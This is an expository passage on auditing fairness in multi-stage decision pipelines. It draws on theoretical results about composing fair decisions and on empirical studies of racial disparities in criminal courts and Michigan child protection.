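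|chance for u − chance for v| ≤ D(u, v)

Two people at distance 0 must have the same chance, and two people at distance 0.4 may have chances up to 40 percentage points apart.

Repeating a fair decision can break this rule. For example, suppose two people at distance 0.4 have a 90% and a 50% chance of passing each stage, which is just within the limit. Their chances of passing three such stages are 73% and 12.5%, about 60 points apart. The gap stays above 40 points for pipelines of two to eight stages. At nine stages it falls back within the limit, but only because both chances have shrunk, and the first person is then about 200 times as likely as the second to get through.

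Combining decisions about different things is riskier still. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a university admits ten students with identical academic qualifications. Two can already pay the tuition, and the other eight need help with some or all of it. The financial aid office can't afford to help everyone, so it offers each of the ten a full package with the same probability, say 50%. The two students with money can then certainly attend, while each of the other eight has a 50% chance. Each office treated all ten equally, yet their chances of attending depend on wealth.

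Bower and colleagues rule out this kind of failure by assuming that every stage uses the same definition of "qualified". Dwork and Ilvento similarly argue that someone has to decide which outcome matters, in this case attendance, and which differences between people may affect it. Neither office would necessarily decide this, because neither is responsible for overall attendance.

Stages can also compete for the same people. Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job and one has just had a baby. A website has room for one advertisement. A seller of household goods bids for the new mother's attention 80% of the time and for the other woman's 20%, and outbids the employer whenever it bids. If the employer treats the women identically, bidding for each half the time, the new mother sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the other woman 40%.

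Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with non-trivial distances between people, and any rule for settling conflicts, there are individually fair decisions that become unfair when they compete. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are, but Dwork and Ilvento cite studies of online advertising as evidence that they happen in practice.

The example also shows how an employer could restore equality between men and women without solving the problem. If too few women see the job advertisement, the employer can bid more for women in general. That reaches more women who are not new mothers, but the household-goods seller still outbids the employer for new mothers. An auditor who compared only men and women might conclude that the fix had worked.

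### Unfair parts, fair whole

A component that looks unfair can also make the whole system fair. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a school holds soccer try-outs before orchestra try-outs, and students who make the soccer team can't join the orchestra. Suppose two students are equally good musicians, but one has a 50% chance of making the soccer team and the other has no chance. If the orchestra accepts each of them 60% of the time when they try out, the soccer player has a 30% overall chance of joining it and the other student has a 60% chance. To make their overall chances equal, the orchestra would have to accept the soccer player at twice the other student's rate, which would look unfair if the orchestra were tested separately.

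The orchestra can correct for this if it knows how likely each student is to reach its try-outs. It divides the lowest of these probabilities, here 50%, by each student's own probability to get the chance of giving that student a normal audition. The soccer player always gets one, but the other musician gets one only half the time. Both now have a 30% chance of joining.

An isolated test would put both musicians in front of the orchestra and find that it accepts one 60% of the time and the other 30%. This difference makes the whole process fair, so an auditor who reported it as discrimination would be raising a false alarm.

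The correction works only if every student has some chance of reaching the try-outs, the orchestra is the only route to the outcome, and the orchestra's estimates of who will arrive are right. If the school moved the soccer try-outs to another term, the same procedure would become unfair. The correction also leaves the orchestra with fewer players unless it raises its acceptance rates.

*Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021) found stages with offsetting biases in a real machine-learning pipeline for predicting credit risk. The pipeline's two early stages transform the data before a model makes the prediction, so they change people's scores without dropping anyone. With both stages in place, the share of women who received a favourable prediction was 0.5 percentage points higher than the share of men. Without them, it was 11.7 points lower. Biswas and Rajan traced the offset to a stage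 that selects which features of the data to use. Judged by itself, that stage favoured women, and an auditor who removed it for that reason could have made the pipeline less fair. Biswas and Rajan avoided this mistake by removing stages, rerunning the rest of the pipeline and comparing the final predictions.

Dwork and Ilvento concluded that tests of separate components support neither good nor bad conclusions about a whole system. They did find arrangements that keep fair components fair:

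- **Choose the task first.** When tasks compete, the system picks one at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and then runs only that task's decision. If the website flips a coin between the two advertisers before either bids, both women see the job advertisement 25% of the time. The cost is that the space stays empty more often.
- **Shuffle the queue.** When the system has to select a fixed number of people, it puts them in random order and applies a fair decision to each until it has filled the places. If it reaches a point where everyone left is needed to fill the remaining places, it takes them all. Without the shuffle, people who hear about a job early, perhaps through friends at the company, have an advantage even if the company assesses each applicant fairly.
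- **Offer good second chances.** Suppose people need only one acceptance, as when they apply to several colleges. If the existing set of decisions is fair as a whole and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of an acceptance, adding another fair decision with at least a 50% chance for everyone keeps it fair.

The last condition doesn't work for an ordinary filter, where a person has to pass every stage. The two people with chances of 90% and 50% both meet the 50% minimum, but their overall chances still end up too far apart.

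### When the outcome depends on who else is left

So far, each person's result at a stage has depended only on that person's own file. Many stages instead compare people with one another, such as when a model ranks a shortlist or a manager promotes the best member of a team. A person's chances then depend on who else passed the earlier stages.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, showed that a two-stage pipeline can be arbitrarily unfair even when each stage is fair on its own. In their simplest proof, everyone belongs to a team, and a company hires one team at random. The company gives every member the top score if it hires one particular team, and zero if it hires any other. If the teams are equally likely to be hired, everyone has the same chance of being hired, and the company scores all members of the hired team alike. But two equally qualified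 people on different teams can be certain of opposite scores if hired, one the top score and the other zero.

In a more realistic example, a company has two teams of five and promotes one person from each. It favours the most qualified, but within a team, two people's chances of promotion never differ by more than their qualifications do (allowing for rounding).

| Team 1 | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Team 2 | Qualification | Chance of promotion |
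|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Frank's chance is much higher because Alice has to compete with Eve and Bob. George has a better chance than Bob despite being less qualified.

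This becomes a disparity between groups if the company assigns them to teams differently. Suppose a company that has struggled to keep minority employees puts the most talented of them on the same team so they can support one another, and spreads talented majority employees across other teams. Dwork and colleagues call this "packing". If talented minority employees end up in Alice's position and talented majority employees in Frank's, the ratio of their promotion rates is 0.61, even if the company hired both groups at the same rate and treated members of each team fairly. A company could also create this disparity on purpose, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was intended.

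Multiplying the stage ratios still gives the right answer here, as long as the auditor measures promotions in the teams the company actually formed. An auditor who tested the promotion rule on randomly mixed teams would miss the problem.

The company also cannot form teams in a way that is fair whatever it decides later. It could make each talented minority employee the only star on a team, which would help them win promotions. But if the company later pays every member of a team an equal bonus based on the team's average quality, these employees will lose out. In the example, the equal bonus is 60 for Alice's team and only 40 for Frank's. A hiring stage that is harmless under one pay policy can therefore be harmful under another, which makes it hard for an auditor to certify the stage permanently.

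The size of a fairness gap depends on the stage from which the auditor measures it. Suppose two similar people each have a 10% chance of being hired, and once hired, one has an 80% chance of promotion and the other 20%. Before hiring, their chances of promotion are 8% and 2%, a gap of 6 points. After hiring, the gap is 60 points, though the ratio is 4 in both cases. Dwork and colleagues suggest that measuring from the start may be enough when the stages follow each other quickly, as when interviews come straight after résumé screening, but that measuring after hiring matters more when promotion comes much later.

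The paper also gives conditions under which such a pipeline is safe. If the later stage gives a person the same score whatever team they are in, an individually fair selection stage is enough. If the team does affect the score, similar people need similar chances of landing in each kind of team. Teams are of the same kind if the later stage would treat those people similarly in them. The selection stage then remains safe with every scoring rule in an agreed family, in the sense that differences in how similar people are treated stay within a fixed multiple of the allowed difference. The company can later switch to another rule in that family without redesigning the selection.

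Two kinds of scoring policy make the condition practical. Under one, replacing a team member with a similar person changes the results only slightly. When fairness is measured from the start, it is then enough that a person who is at least as likely as another to be selected overall is also at least as likely to be selected with any given set of teammates. Packing breaks this rule, because swapping one of the talented minority employees for an equally talented majority employee produces a team that the company would never hire. Fairness measured after hiring needs a stricter selection method.

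Under the other policy, scores depend only on how many people the team has at each quality level. The company can then choose a mix of levels and select fairly within each one, provided the mix roughly matches the proportions in the whole pool, with some allowance for differences between levels.

These guarantees all depend on knowing how similar any two people are for the task, which Dwork and Ilvento had already called the main practical barrier to using individual fairness. The 2020 proofs also cover only one selection followed by one scoring stage, and they assume the same measure of similarity for both. A company that hires engineers for their technical skill and promotes them for their ability to manage people does not meet that assumption.

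## What criminal-justice studies found by following cases through every stage

An auditor can avoid the errors of testing each stage in isolation by following the same cases from entry to outcome, as criminologists have done with court records. They found that Black and Latino defendants in several places were more likely than similar white defendants to take the harshest route through the courts. But the disadvantage rarely grew at every stage, and in one city it had disappeared by the end of that route.

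### Linking the records

In a criminal case, the police record the arrest, the jail records the booking, the prosecutor records the charges, and the court records the verdict and sentence. To follow a case through all these records, researchers need an identifier that the agencies share, and often there isn't one.

One solution is to use the records of a single agency that handles a case through most of the process. *Cumulative disadvantage* (Kutateladze, Andiloro and colleagues, 2014) followed 185,275 cases through the records of the New York County District Attorney, who prosecutes crime in Manhattan. The cases closed in 2010 and 2011 and included every misdemeanour (159,206) and five common types of felony (26,069). The records included plea offers only from a defendant's first court appearance, when few felony defendants plead guilty, so the plea analysis covers only misdemeanours.

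Linking records from several agencies is harder. In *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Disparities from Arrest to Sentencing*, Kotlaja, Jensen and colleagues (2026) tried to trace cases in San Francisco, New Orleans and Pima County, Arizona, but succeeded only in San Francisco. Even there, they could follow only 11,111 (57.5%) of the 19,308 jail bookings with full demographic information through every stage.

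The three New Orleans datasets had no common identifier, and one lacked essential information for 43% of its cases, so Kotlaja and colleagues had to analyse each dataset separately. Compared with white men, Black men had 48% higher odds of pretrial detention, 33% higher odds of conviction and 60% higher odds of incarceration. Their summary calls this a growing disparity, but the figure for conviction is lower than the one for detention. The three figures also describe different sets of cases, so we can't use them to trace what happened to any one group of people from detention to incarceration.

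A dataset now links individuals' records across the courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales. Lymperopoulou (2025), in *Cumulative disadvantage and ethnic inequalities in the criminal justice system*, described plans to use it to follow cases from pretrial detention to the period after sentencing.

### What each method estimates

Researchers have three main ways to analyse such records, and each answers a different question.

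A separate regression for each stage estimates the disparity among the people who reach it, holding constant other recorded characteristics such as the charge and prior arrests. If the regression also holds earlier decisions constant, its estimate excludes any disparity that arose through those decisions. In Manhattan, Black defendants had higher odds of incarceration than similar white defendants, but when Kutateladze and colleagues added the prosecutor's plea offer to the model for misdemeanours, the difference was no longer statistically significant. An offer that included jail or prison multiplied the odds of incarceration by 17.5, and prosecutors made such offers to Black defendants more often. An auditor who saw only the model that included plea offers might conclude that the whole process was unbiased.

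Path analysis estimates how much of a disparity results from an earlier decision. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely than similar white defendants to be in jail before trial, and pretrial detention adds 20 points to anyone's chance of prison. The indirect effect is 10% of 20 points, or 2 points. If judges also send Black defendants to prison 3 points more often than white defendants with the same detention status, the total effect is 5 points. A separate regression that controlled for detention would capture only the 3 points. The calculation assumes that nothing unmeasured, such as the strength of the evidence, affects both detention and sentence.

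**Whole-path probabilities** are a model's estimates of how likely each group is to take each complete route through the system, such as "detained, not dismissed, incarcerated", if the groups' other characteristics were the same. They are the closest equivalent to an end-to-end ratio that compares similar people.

Most of these studies report odds, which can make a disparity look larger than it is. In San Francisco, Black people had 41% higher odds of pretrial detention than white people. In a case that Kotlaja and colleagues define as typical, this means an 81.6% probability of detention for Black people and 75.9% for white people, a ratio of 1.08. The probability of release was 18.4% for Black people and 24.1% for white people, a ratio of 0.76. An auditor has to convert odds to probabilities before combining stages.

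### The Manhattan cases

Prosecutors in Manhattan accepted 96% of the cases that police brought them, with almost no difference between groups, but disparities appeared at later stages. The table compares each group's odds with those of white defendants, after Kutateladze and colleagues controlled for the charges, criminal record, age, sex, type of lawyer and neighbourhood of arrest.

| Decision | Black defendants | Latino defendants | Asian defendants |
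|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial detention | 48% higher | 14% higher | 59% lower |
| Dismissal of the case | 35% higher | 35% higher | 8% higher |
| Plea offer that includes jail (misdemeanours) | 67% higher | 21% higher | 67% lower |
| Incarceration | 30% higher | No significant difference | 51% lower |

Black and Latino defendants had their cases dismissed more often. Dismissal is the only favourable outcome in the table, so this disparity benefited them, unlike the others. Someone who studied only dismissals would have concluded that the system favoured them.

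To see how these decisions combined, the researchers estimated how likely defendants were to follow entire paths through the system. The harshest path for felony defendants was detention, no dismissal and incarceration. The probability of following it was 33% for Black defendants, 30% for Latino defendants, 28% for white defendants and 15% for Asian defendants. For the 7,226 Black felony defendants in the data, the 5-point difference from white defendants amounts to 361 more people on that path.

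Readers can also use the published probabilities to calculate the ratio at each stage of that route, though only approximately, because the probabilities are rounded to whole percentages.

| Step | White | Black | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 54% | 60% | 1.11 |
| Not dismissed, if detained | 78% | 75% | 0.96 |
| Incarcerated, if detained and not dismissed | 67% | 73% | 1.10 |
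| Whole route | 28% | 33% | 1.18 |

The three stage ratios, none of them large on its own, multiply to 1.18. Dismissals offset a little of the disparity from detention, but sentencing then added more.

Even the ratio for the whole route leaves out another 15% of Black felony defendants and 12% of white ones, who were jailed before trial and then had their cases dismissed. An audit that looked only at sentences would count these cases as successes, although the defendants had been jailed.

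### Early decisions and indirect routes

Other studies also found larger disparities before sentencing than during it. Omori (2019), in *“Nickel and Dimed” for Drug Crime*, examined 34,814 drug defendants from the most populous US counties between 1990 and 2006. Racial disparities in sentencing were fairly small, especially in sentence length. Larger disparities arose at earlier stages, where officials had more discretion, and indirectly affected sentences. With other characteristics held at their average, a white defendant had a 28.5% chance of pretrial detention, compared with about 37.5% for a Black defendant and 40% for a Latino defendant.

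The result for sentence length is less certain than the others. Only people sentenced to prison have a sentence length, so the analysis must correct for how they were selected. In Omori's model of prison terms, this correction overlapped heavily with the other variables, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Omori judged the problem tolerable because the sample was large.

In *Is the impact of cumulative disadvantage on sentencing greater for black defendants?*, Wooldredge, Frank and colleagues (2015) studied 3,459 felony defendants in one large northern US jurisdiction. According to Kurlychek and Johnson, Wooldredge and colleagues used path analysis and found that pretrial detention accounted for much of the racial disparity in sentencing, because judges detained Black defendants more often and detention raised the odds of incarceration.

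*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pretrial Processes* (2024), a report by the US research organisation MDRC, covers seven jurisdictions, but only one had the data for a path analysis of the whole pretrial process. In that jurisdiction, disparities accumulated, and Black and Hispanic people received longer sentences than white people. Part of the gap came through charging decisions. Bond amounts and pretrial detention contributed more to it even when the researchers held charging constant. This is good evidence that disparities can accumulate, but not that they typically do, because the other six jurisdictions lacked the data for the same test.

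A 2013 study by Stolzenberg, D'Alessio and Eitle found little sign of a strong race effect at the early stages of bail and pretrial detention, according to a summary by the Prison Policy Initiative, a US research and advocacy group. But Black defendants were more likely to be sentenced to incarceration and to receive longer sentences. The researchers pooled the effects from eight decision points and found an overall disadvantage for Black defendants but not for Hispanic defendants. Their method treated the stages as independent, but the stages usually are not.

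Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Kutateladze and colleagues point out that three earlier studies, including this one, used different techniques to analyse the same national series of court data and reached somewhat different conclusions. In another of the three, Sutton calculated the probability of each outcome given the decisions before it. Kurlychek and Johnson report the result as a 26% higher rate of disadvantage for Black and Hispanic defendants. An auditor should therefore be more confident that a total disparity exists than about which stage it began at.

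### Evidence against accumulation

The largest test of whether disparities grow from stage to stage produced mostly negative results. In *Pathways Through Juvenile Justice*, Zane, Welsh and colleagues (2022) analysed 95,670 referrals to juvenile courts in 140 counties across four US states. They identified 14 possible routes from intake to final outcome and ranked them from least to most punitive. They reasoned that if disadvantage accumulates, disparities should grow as the routes become more punitive.

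Zane and colleagues found that neither the relative nor the absolute disparities increased steadily from the least to the most punitive route. Young people from minority groups were more likely than white young people to take some of the lenient routes. However, there were large differences in detention, and the disparities were greatest on the most punitive routes. Zane and colleagues concluded that support for the cumulative disadvantage hypothesis was limited.

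This is evidence against accumulation only to the extent that the test could have detected it. The invented footage system from the first section is a useful check because each of its three stages is 10% more likely to advance members of group B. Sorting everyone by how far they got gives four routes.

| Route, from least to most burdensome | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
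| No usable face | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 | −1,000 |
| A face but no name | 8,000 | 8,580 | 1.07 | +580 |
| A name but no recommendation | 1,000 | 1,089 | 1.09 | +89 |
| Recommended for questioning | 1,000 | 1,331 | 1.33 | +331 |

The ratio rises from row to row, but the difference does not, so a system biased in the same direction at every stage can still fail the test for absolute disparities. The finding on relative disparities is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the juvenile courts did not disadvantage minority youths in the same way at each decision.

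But the final disparity can be large even when the ratios don't rise steadily. For felonies in Manhattan, the ratios of Black to white defendants on the six routes, from least to most punitive, are 1.00, 1.25, 0.74, 0.86, 1.00 and 1.18. These ratios would also fail the test, yet Black defendants were 18% more likely to end up on the most punitive route. For a pipeline auditor, that disparity matters more than whether the ratios rise steadily.

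The San Francisco results fit the accumulation hypothesis less well. Despite the disparity in detention, Kotlaja and colleagues estimate that Black and white people were almost equally likely to take the most restrictive route of detention, no diversion, conviction and incarceration (25.9% and 26.0%). Diversion means sending someone to a programme, such as a drug court, instead of prosecuting them in the ordinary way. Black people were less likely to take the lenient route from release to diversion (1.5%, compared with 2.4% of white people, a ratio of 0.63).

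The early disparity did not persist because, among defendants who were not diverted, Black defendants had slightly lower odds of conviction than white defendants, and the two groups had the same odds of incarceration once convicted. Kotlaja and colleagues suggest that the difference in convictions may itself result from earlier bias. If more white people left through diversion, the white defendants who remained may have faced stronger cases.

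Diversion probably can't explain the whole 1.8-point gap in conviction rates, though. The diversion rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for white people. Even if none of those extra people would have been convicted, removing them would raise the white conviction rate by only about 1 point. Selection at arrest might account for the rest, but the data cover only people police booked into jail, not those they cited and released.

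The San Francisco results also need some caution because the data undercount diversion and the published racial breakdown of the 11,111 people adds up to 12,708. In Pima County, Kotlaja and colleagues found that disparities varied by stage and group and did not compound in a simple way. Their summary gives Black people's excess odds of detention as 16% in one passage and at least 41% in another.

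### What the records leave out

Nearly all these studies begin after an arrest, so they can't detect bias in whom the police arrest. In the dissertation *Cumulative racial inequality of drug defendants*, Omori notes that people arrested for drug crimes are not representative of people who use drugs.

Starting the analysis at a late stage can even reverse the apparent direction of bias. Suppose two groups of equal size commit the same number of crimes, and police make 90 well-founded arrests in each. They also make 10 baseless arrests in group A and 30 in group B. Prosecutors then dismiss every baseless case. From arrest onwards, group B seems to get better treatment, because prosecutors drop 25% of its cases and only 10% of group A's. But 90 people from each group go forward, and police have arrested three times as many innocent people in group B.

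Something like this may explain the dismissals in Manhattan. Defendants with prior arrests were more likely to have their cases dismissed, possibly because police arrest people they already know on weaker evidence. Kutateladze and colleagues also suggest that victims and witnesses may have been less likely to appear in cases with Black and Latino defendants. The data did not include the reasons for dismissals or a reliable measure of the strength of the evidence, and the researchers call both explanations highly speculative.

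The office's screening practice further complicates the comparison. Manhattan prosecutors accepted almost every case at the start, so they dropped weak ones later. An office with stricter screening would reject some of those cases at intake, and its dismissal figures would be quite different even if the same people went free.

Controlling for criminal history can hide earlier bias. Researchers control for it because courts are supposed to consider it, but a record reflects past policing as well as past behaviour. In Manhattan, Black defendants had an average of 5.05 prior arrests and white defendants 1.90, and having any prior arrest nearly quadrupled the odds of detention. Before any controls, the odds of detention were 2.4 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Controlling for criminal history and the current charges reduced this ratio to 1.55, and adding the type of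 lawyer and neighbourhood reduced it to 1.48. If heavier policing produced some of those prior arrests, part of the reduction comes from counting earlier bias as a legitimate difference between defendants.

*Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer, 2023) describes two men, one white and one Black, whom police in Alamance County, North Carolina, arrested in July 2017 on separate breaking-and-entering charges. Each had one earlier conviction for the same crime and two for possessing cocaine, and each faced eight to ten months in prison. A regression would treat them as identical, even though the same record could reflect different behaviour if police had searched one of them more often than the other.

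*Perpetuating Disadvantage* (Houlihan, 2024) examined how much bias criminal records contain by comparing official outcomes with what people said about their own offending in a long-running US survey of young people. The evidence was mixed. Among people who reported similar offending, racial differences in arrest, conviction and incarceration were more consistent than ethnic differences, and socioeconomic status and individual risk factors accounted for much of both. Houlihan concluded that records are "imperfect proxies" for past offending. Self-reports are also imperfect, since people may forget or conceal what they did.

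Records can also carry a disparity from one system into another. *The collateral cost of juvenile adjudications in adult sentencing* found that when sentencing guidelines count juvenile offences, Black and male defendants are more likely to be affected and receive larger sentence increases. Changing the guidelines could reduce the effect for many defendants but could not remove the differences between groups.

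These weaknesses can distort the measured disparity in either direction. Controlling for a biased record makes the disparity look too small, while failing to control for a real difference between cases can make it look too large. An auditor can report the figures with and without the disputed control, as the Manhattan study did, to show readers how much the control changes them.

### What carries over to AI pipelines

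Auditors of AI pipelines can use the same method as these studies, recording every case from entry, calculating each group's chance of taking each complete route, and looking for harm along the way as well as at the end. They also face the same problem of biased controls, because an earlier model's score can be biased just as a criminal record can. The sizes of the disparities don't transfer, so a ratio of 1.18 in Manhattan courts can't be used to predict the disparity in a hiring or lending system.

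One advantage software has over courts is that it can keep complete logs. In the Manhattan study, researchers could not tell from the data whether a dismissal came before or after a plea offer. A pipeline with time-stamped logs records that order. It can also avoid losing cases, whereas the San Francisco study lost 42.5% of its cases.

The second advantage is that an auditor can run the same case again. Criminologists can't try a defendant twice, once after months in jail and once after months at home, so they compare different people and hope they have measured every difference that matters. With software, an auditor can change one stage's output, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the final recommendation changes. Some AI models give different answers to the same input, so this may take many runs per case. It also works only if someone has kept the original inputs and the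 exact version of each model.

Rerunning a case shows only what the software would do. It can't show how a detained person's life would have gone if released, or whether a human reviewer would have decided differently after seeing a different score. It also can't include people who never entered the pipeline.

Finally, the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to. In Manhattan, the arresting officer recorded the defendant's race as the officer perceived it, and that entry stayed with the case through the courts. Many AI pipelines don't record group membership, so a company may be unable to calculate ratios between groups even if it logs every score and decision.

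## Tracing a total disparity back to the stages that caused it

Once an auditor finds a disparity at the end of a pipeline, the operator will want to know which stage to fix. Stage ratios are a useful start, but they cover everyone who reached a stage, so they can't separate bias at that stage from differences in who arrived there. To separate the two, the auditor has to compare similar cases and decide what "similar" means. Researchers have done this for human decision-makers in child protection and pretrial detention. With software, an auditor can also replace a stage and rerun the same cases.

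### What to control for

An auditor comparing cases can make two opposite errors. One is *omitted variable bias*, which comes from leaving out a factor that legitimately explains part of a difference. This can make a disparity look too large or hide one. For example, if a lender approves two groups equally often even though one has fewer unpaid debts, the raw comparison shows no gap, but the lender is holding the group with fewer debts to a higher standard.

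The other error is *included variable bias*, which comes from controlling for a factor that results from earlier bias or is irrelevant to the decision's purpose. For example, in the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the company required a high-school diploma for internal transfers. Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schools, and the diploma had no bearing on how well they could do the jobs. An analyst who controlled for education would have found no disparity, because the company treated Black and white employees the same if they had the same schooling.

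The right controls depend on what the auditor wants to find out, as Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2023) explain in *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*. An auditor testing whether officials treat people differently because of their race should control for nearly everything the officials could see. If the question is whether a practice burdens one group without good reason, the auditor should control only for what the decision is supposed to track, which in pretrial detention is the risk that a defendant will endanger the public or fail to appear in court. Controlling for income as well would remove any disparity that works through income from the results, even if income is unrelated to risk.

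### Direct and systemic discrimination

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) defines *total discrimination* as the disparity between equally qualified people from different groups, and divides it into the sum of two parts. *Direct discrimination* is the difference in how a decision-maker treats two people whose files are identical except for their group. *Systemic discrimination* is the difference that comes from equally qualified people having different files, often because someone treated them differently earlier.

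Their main example is a company where a recruiter predicts how productive each applicant will be and a hiring manager uses the prediction to set a wage. Suppose a man and a woman would each produce $20 of value an hour. The recruiter correctly reports $20 for the woman but reports $21 for the man. The table compares a manager who trusts the recruiter with one who knows about the bias and corrects for it. Positive amounts favour the man.

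| | Direct | Systemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager pays whatever the recruiter reports | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Manager deducts $1 from every man's figure | −$1 | $1 | $0 |

A *paired-case test*, which compares two cases that are identical except for one group attribute, would give the wrong impression of both managers. It would show no discrimination by the manager who passes on the recruiter's bias, and discrimination against men by the manager who removes it.

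The manager in the second row may be rare. In a later version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues asked real hiring managers to rate résumés, and told them about an earlier study in which employers discriminated against Black applicants for entry-level jobs. Some résumés had Black names and the thinner work experience that would result from such discrimination. The managers still rated these applicants' chances of being hired about 0.2 standard deviations lower than those of applicants with white names and typical white work experience. Nearly all of the difference came from the work experience rather than the names.

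The size of the systemic part depends on what counts as "equally qualified". Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, notes that defining discrimination in general often requires specifying in what ways people must be equal to merit equal treatment. If an auditor compares applicants who would do the job equally well today, the effects of unequal access to training count as a legitimate difference. If the auditor compares people who were equally able when they left school, those effects count as systemic discrimination. Neither choice is wrong, but the auditor has to state which one they used.

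To measure both parts, Bohren and colleagues developed the *iterated audit*, which tests for direct discrimination at each stage and measures how the result of one stage affects the next. They sent fictitious applications to car-industry employers. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one job on their résumé, the gap was only 4 points. But having that job raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 10 points, and Black applicants were less likely to get that first job.

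The researchers combined these results with data on job openings and on how often callbacks lead to jobs. They estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic, so an ordinary test of second-round employers would have missed that half. The estimate relies partly on calculation, since nobody followed real applicants from one job to the next.

### Child protection in Michigan

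*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to real foster care cases in Michigan. A screener answers a call to the state's child-abuse hotline and decides whether to pass it on. An investigator then visits the family and decides whether to remove the child. Screeners passed on about 60% of calls, and investigators placed about 3.4% of the children they investigated in foster care. The study analysed screeners using 206,570 calls and investigators using 244,576 investigations.

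Both decisions are supposed to depend on whether the child would be maltreated at home. As a proxy, Baron and colleagues used whether the state opened another investigation within six months. The records show this for children who stayed at home, but not for children who went into foster care. An auditor can't leave those children out, because investigators judged them to be most at risk.

The way cases are assigned offers a solution. The hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest, and local offices mostly assign investigators in rotation. Screeners on the same shift therefore get a similar mix of calls, but their calls lead to foster care at different rates. If one screener's calls never led to foster care, every child in those calls would stay at home, and the records would show how many in each group were maltreated again.

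Baron and colleagues plotted each of 162 screeners' placement rate against the rate of later maltreatment among the children left at home, then extended the fitted line to a placement rate of zero. This method does not require a screener who placed no children. Many screeners' placement rates were already close to zero, so the extrapolation was short. By this estimate, 12.9% of the Black children and 14.1% of the white children in the hotline calls would suffer further maltreatment if left at home.

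With these totals, an auditor can calculate by subtraction how often screeners sent calls on to investigators. Of 1,000 calls about Black children, about 129 would involve a child with this potential for maltreatment. Suppose screeners rejected 47 of those 129 calls (an invented figure). They must then have sent on the other 82, or 64%. The auditor can compare that rate with the rate for white children with the same potential, then make the same comparison for children without it. Baron and colleagues repeated the procedure for the investigators.

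The table shows how many percentage points more often each stage passed on Black children than white children, measured in three ways.

| Stage | Raw gap | Gap after controlling for recorded characteristics | Gap at equal maltreatment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Investigation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Both errors may be at work here. White children who reached an investigator had a higher risk of further maltreatment than Black children (17.5% compared with 15.5%), so fair investigators would have placed white children more often. The raw gap doesn't account for this difference in risk, so it understates the disparity. The controlled gap is even smaller, perhaps because bias operates through some of the controls, such as the type of allegation or the family's neighbourhood. Following the usual advice to add more controls would have made an auditor's estimate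 less accurate.

The extrapolation has a limited effect because so few children go into foster care. Even under the most extreme assumptions about how many of them would have been maltreated at home, the screening gap stays between about 4.95 and 5.1 points, and the investigation gap between about 1.2 and 2.1. It is harder to rule out that an investigator's visit itself changes how parents behave. When Baron and colleagues allowed for such an effect, they could still put the investigation gap between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

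If people report Black families more readily than white ones, the proxy will overstate Black children's risk, and the study will have understated the disparity. The study also leaves out any bias in who makes the first call, since it starts when the call comes in.

### Dividing the gap between the two stages

Across both stages, calls about Black children were 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same maltreatment potential. As a percentage of the overall rate at each stage, Baron and colleagues put the gap at 8% for screeners' decisions to refer calls for investigation, 50% for investigators' decisions to place children in foster care, and 55% for the two stages together. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the total gap, and investigators for the rest.

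The share is a range because it depends on which stage we assume is fixed first. A rough calculation uses the raw placement rates among children who reached an investigator, 4.2% for Black children and 3.0% for white children. Without the 5-point gap in screening, 5 fewer Black children per 100 calls would reach an investigator.

- **Fix the screeners first.** Investigators would have placed 4.2% of those 5 children, so the change prevents 0.21 placements per 100 calls. That is 19% of the total gap of 1.1.
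- **Fix the investigators first.** They now place Black children at the white rate of 3.0%, so fixing the screeners afterwards prevents only 0.15 placements, or 14% of the gap.

Logarithms give a check that doesn't depend on the order. Stage ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and each stage's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the end-to-end ratio. For the screeners, log 1.08 ÷ log 1.55 is about 18%, which is within the published range. The check is only approximate because these percentages are relative to overall rates and aren't true ratios between the groups, which is also why 1.08 × 1.50 is 1.62 and not 1.55.

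A stage's average can hide opposite biases among the people who make its decisions. Among children with maltreatment potential, white investigators placed Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than white children, while Black investigators placed them 5.7 points less often. The overall gap reflects the white majority among Michigan's investigators. An AI pipeline that splits cases among several models could have the same problem. If it splits them at random, an auditor could also use the Michigan method to estimate outcomes that the pipeline's own decisions keep anyone from observing.

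### Who was harmed

It is not clear whether the disparity in Michigan harmed Black children, because the gap in foster care was much larger among children with the potential for further maltreatment. In that group, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children went into foster care. Among children without that potential, the gap was only about half a percentage point and not statistically significant. But these children made up about 86% of calls, so even a gap that small would account for roughly 40% of the overall disparity.

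Earlier research in Michigan found that when Black and white children on the borderline for placement went into foster care, they suffered less maltreatment afterwards, did better at school and had less contact with the criminal justice system as adults. If that is right, the system may have failed white children at high risk by leaving them at home. Baron and colleagues estimate that lowering the placement rate for Black children to match the rate for white children would *widen* the racial gap in adult convictions by 10%.

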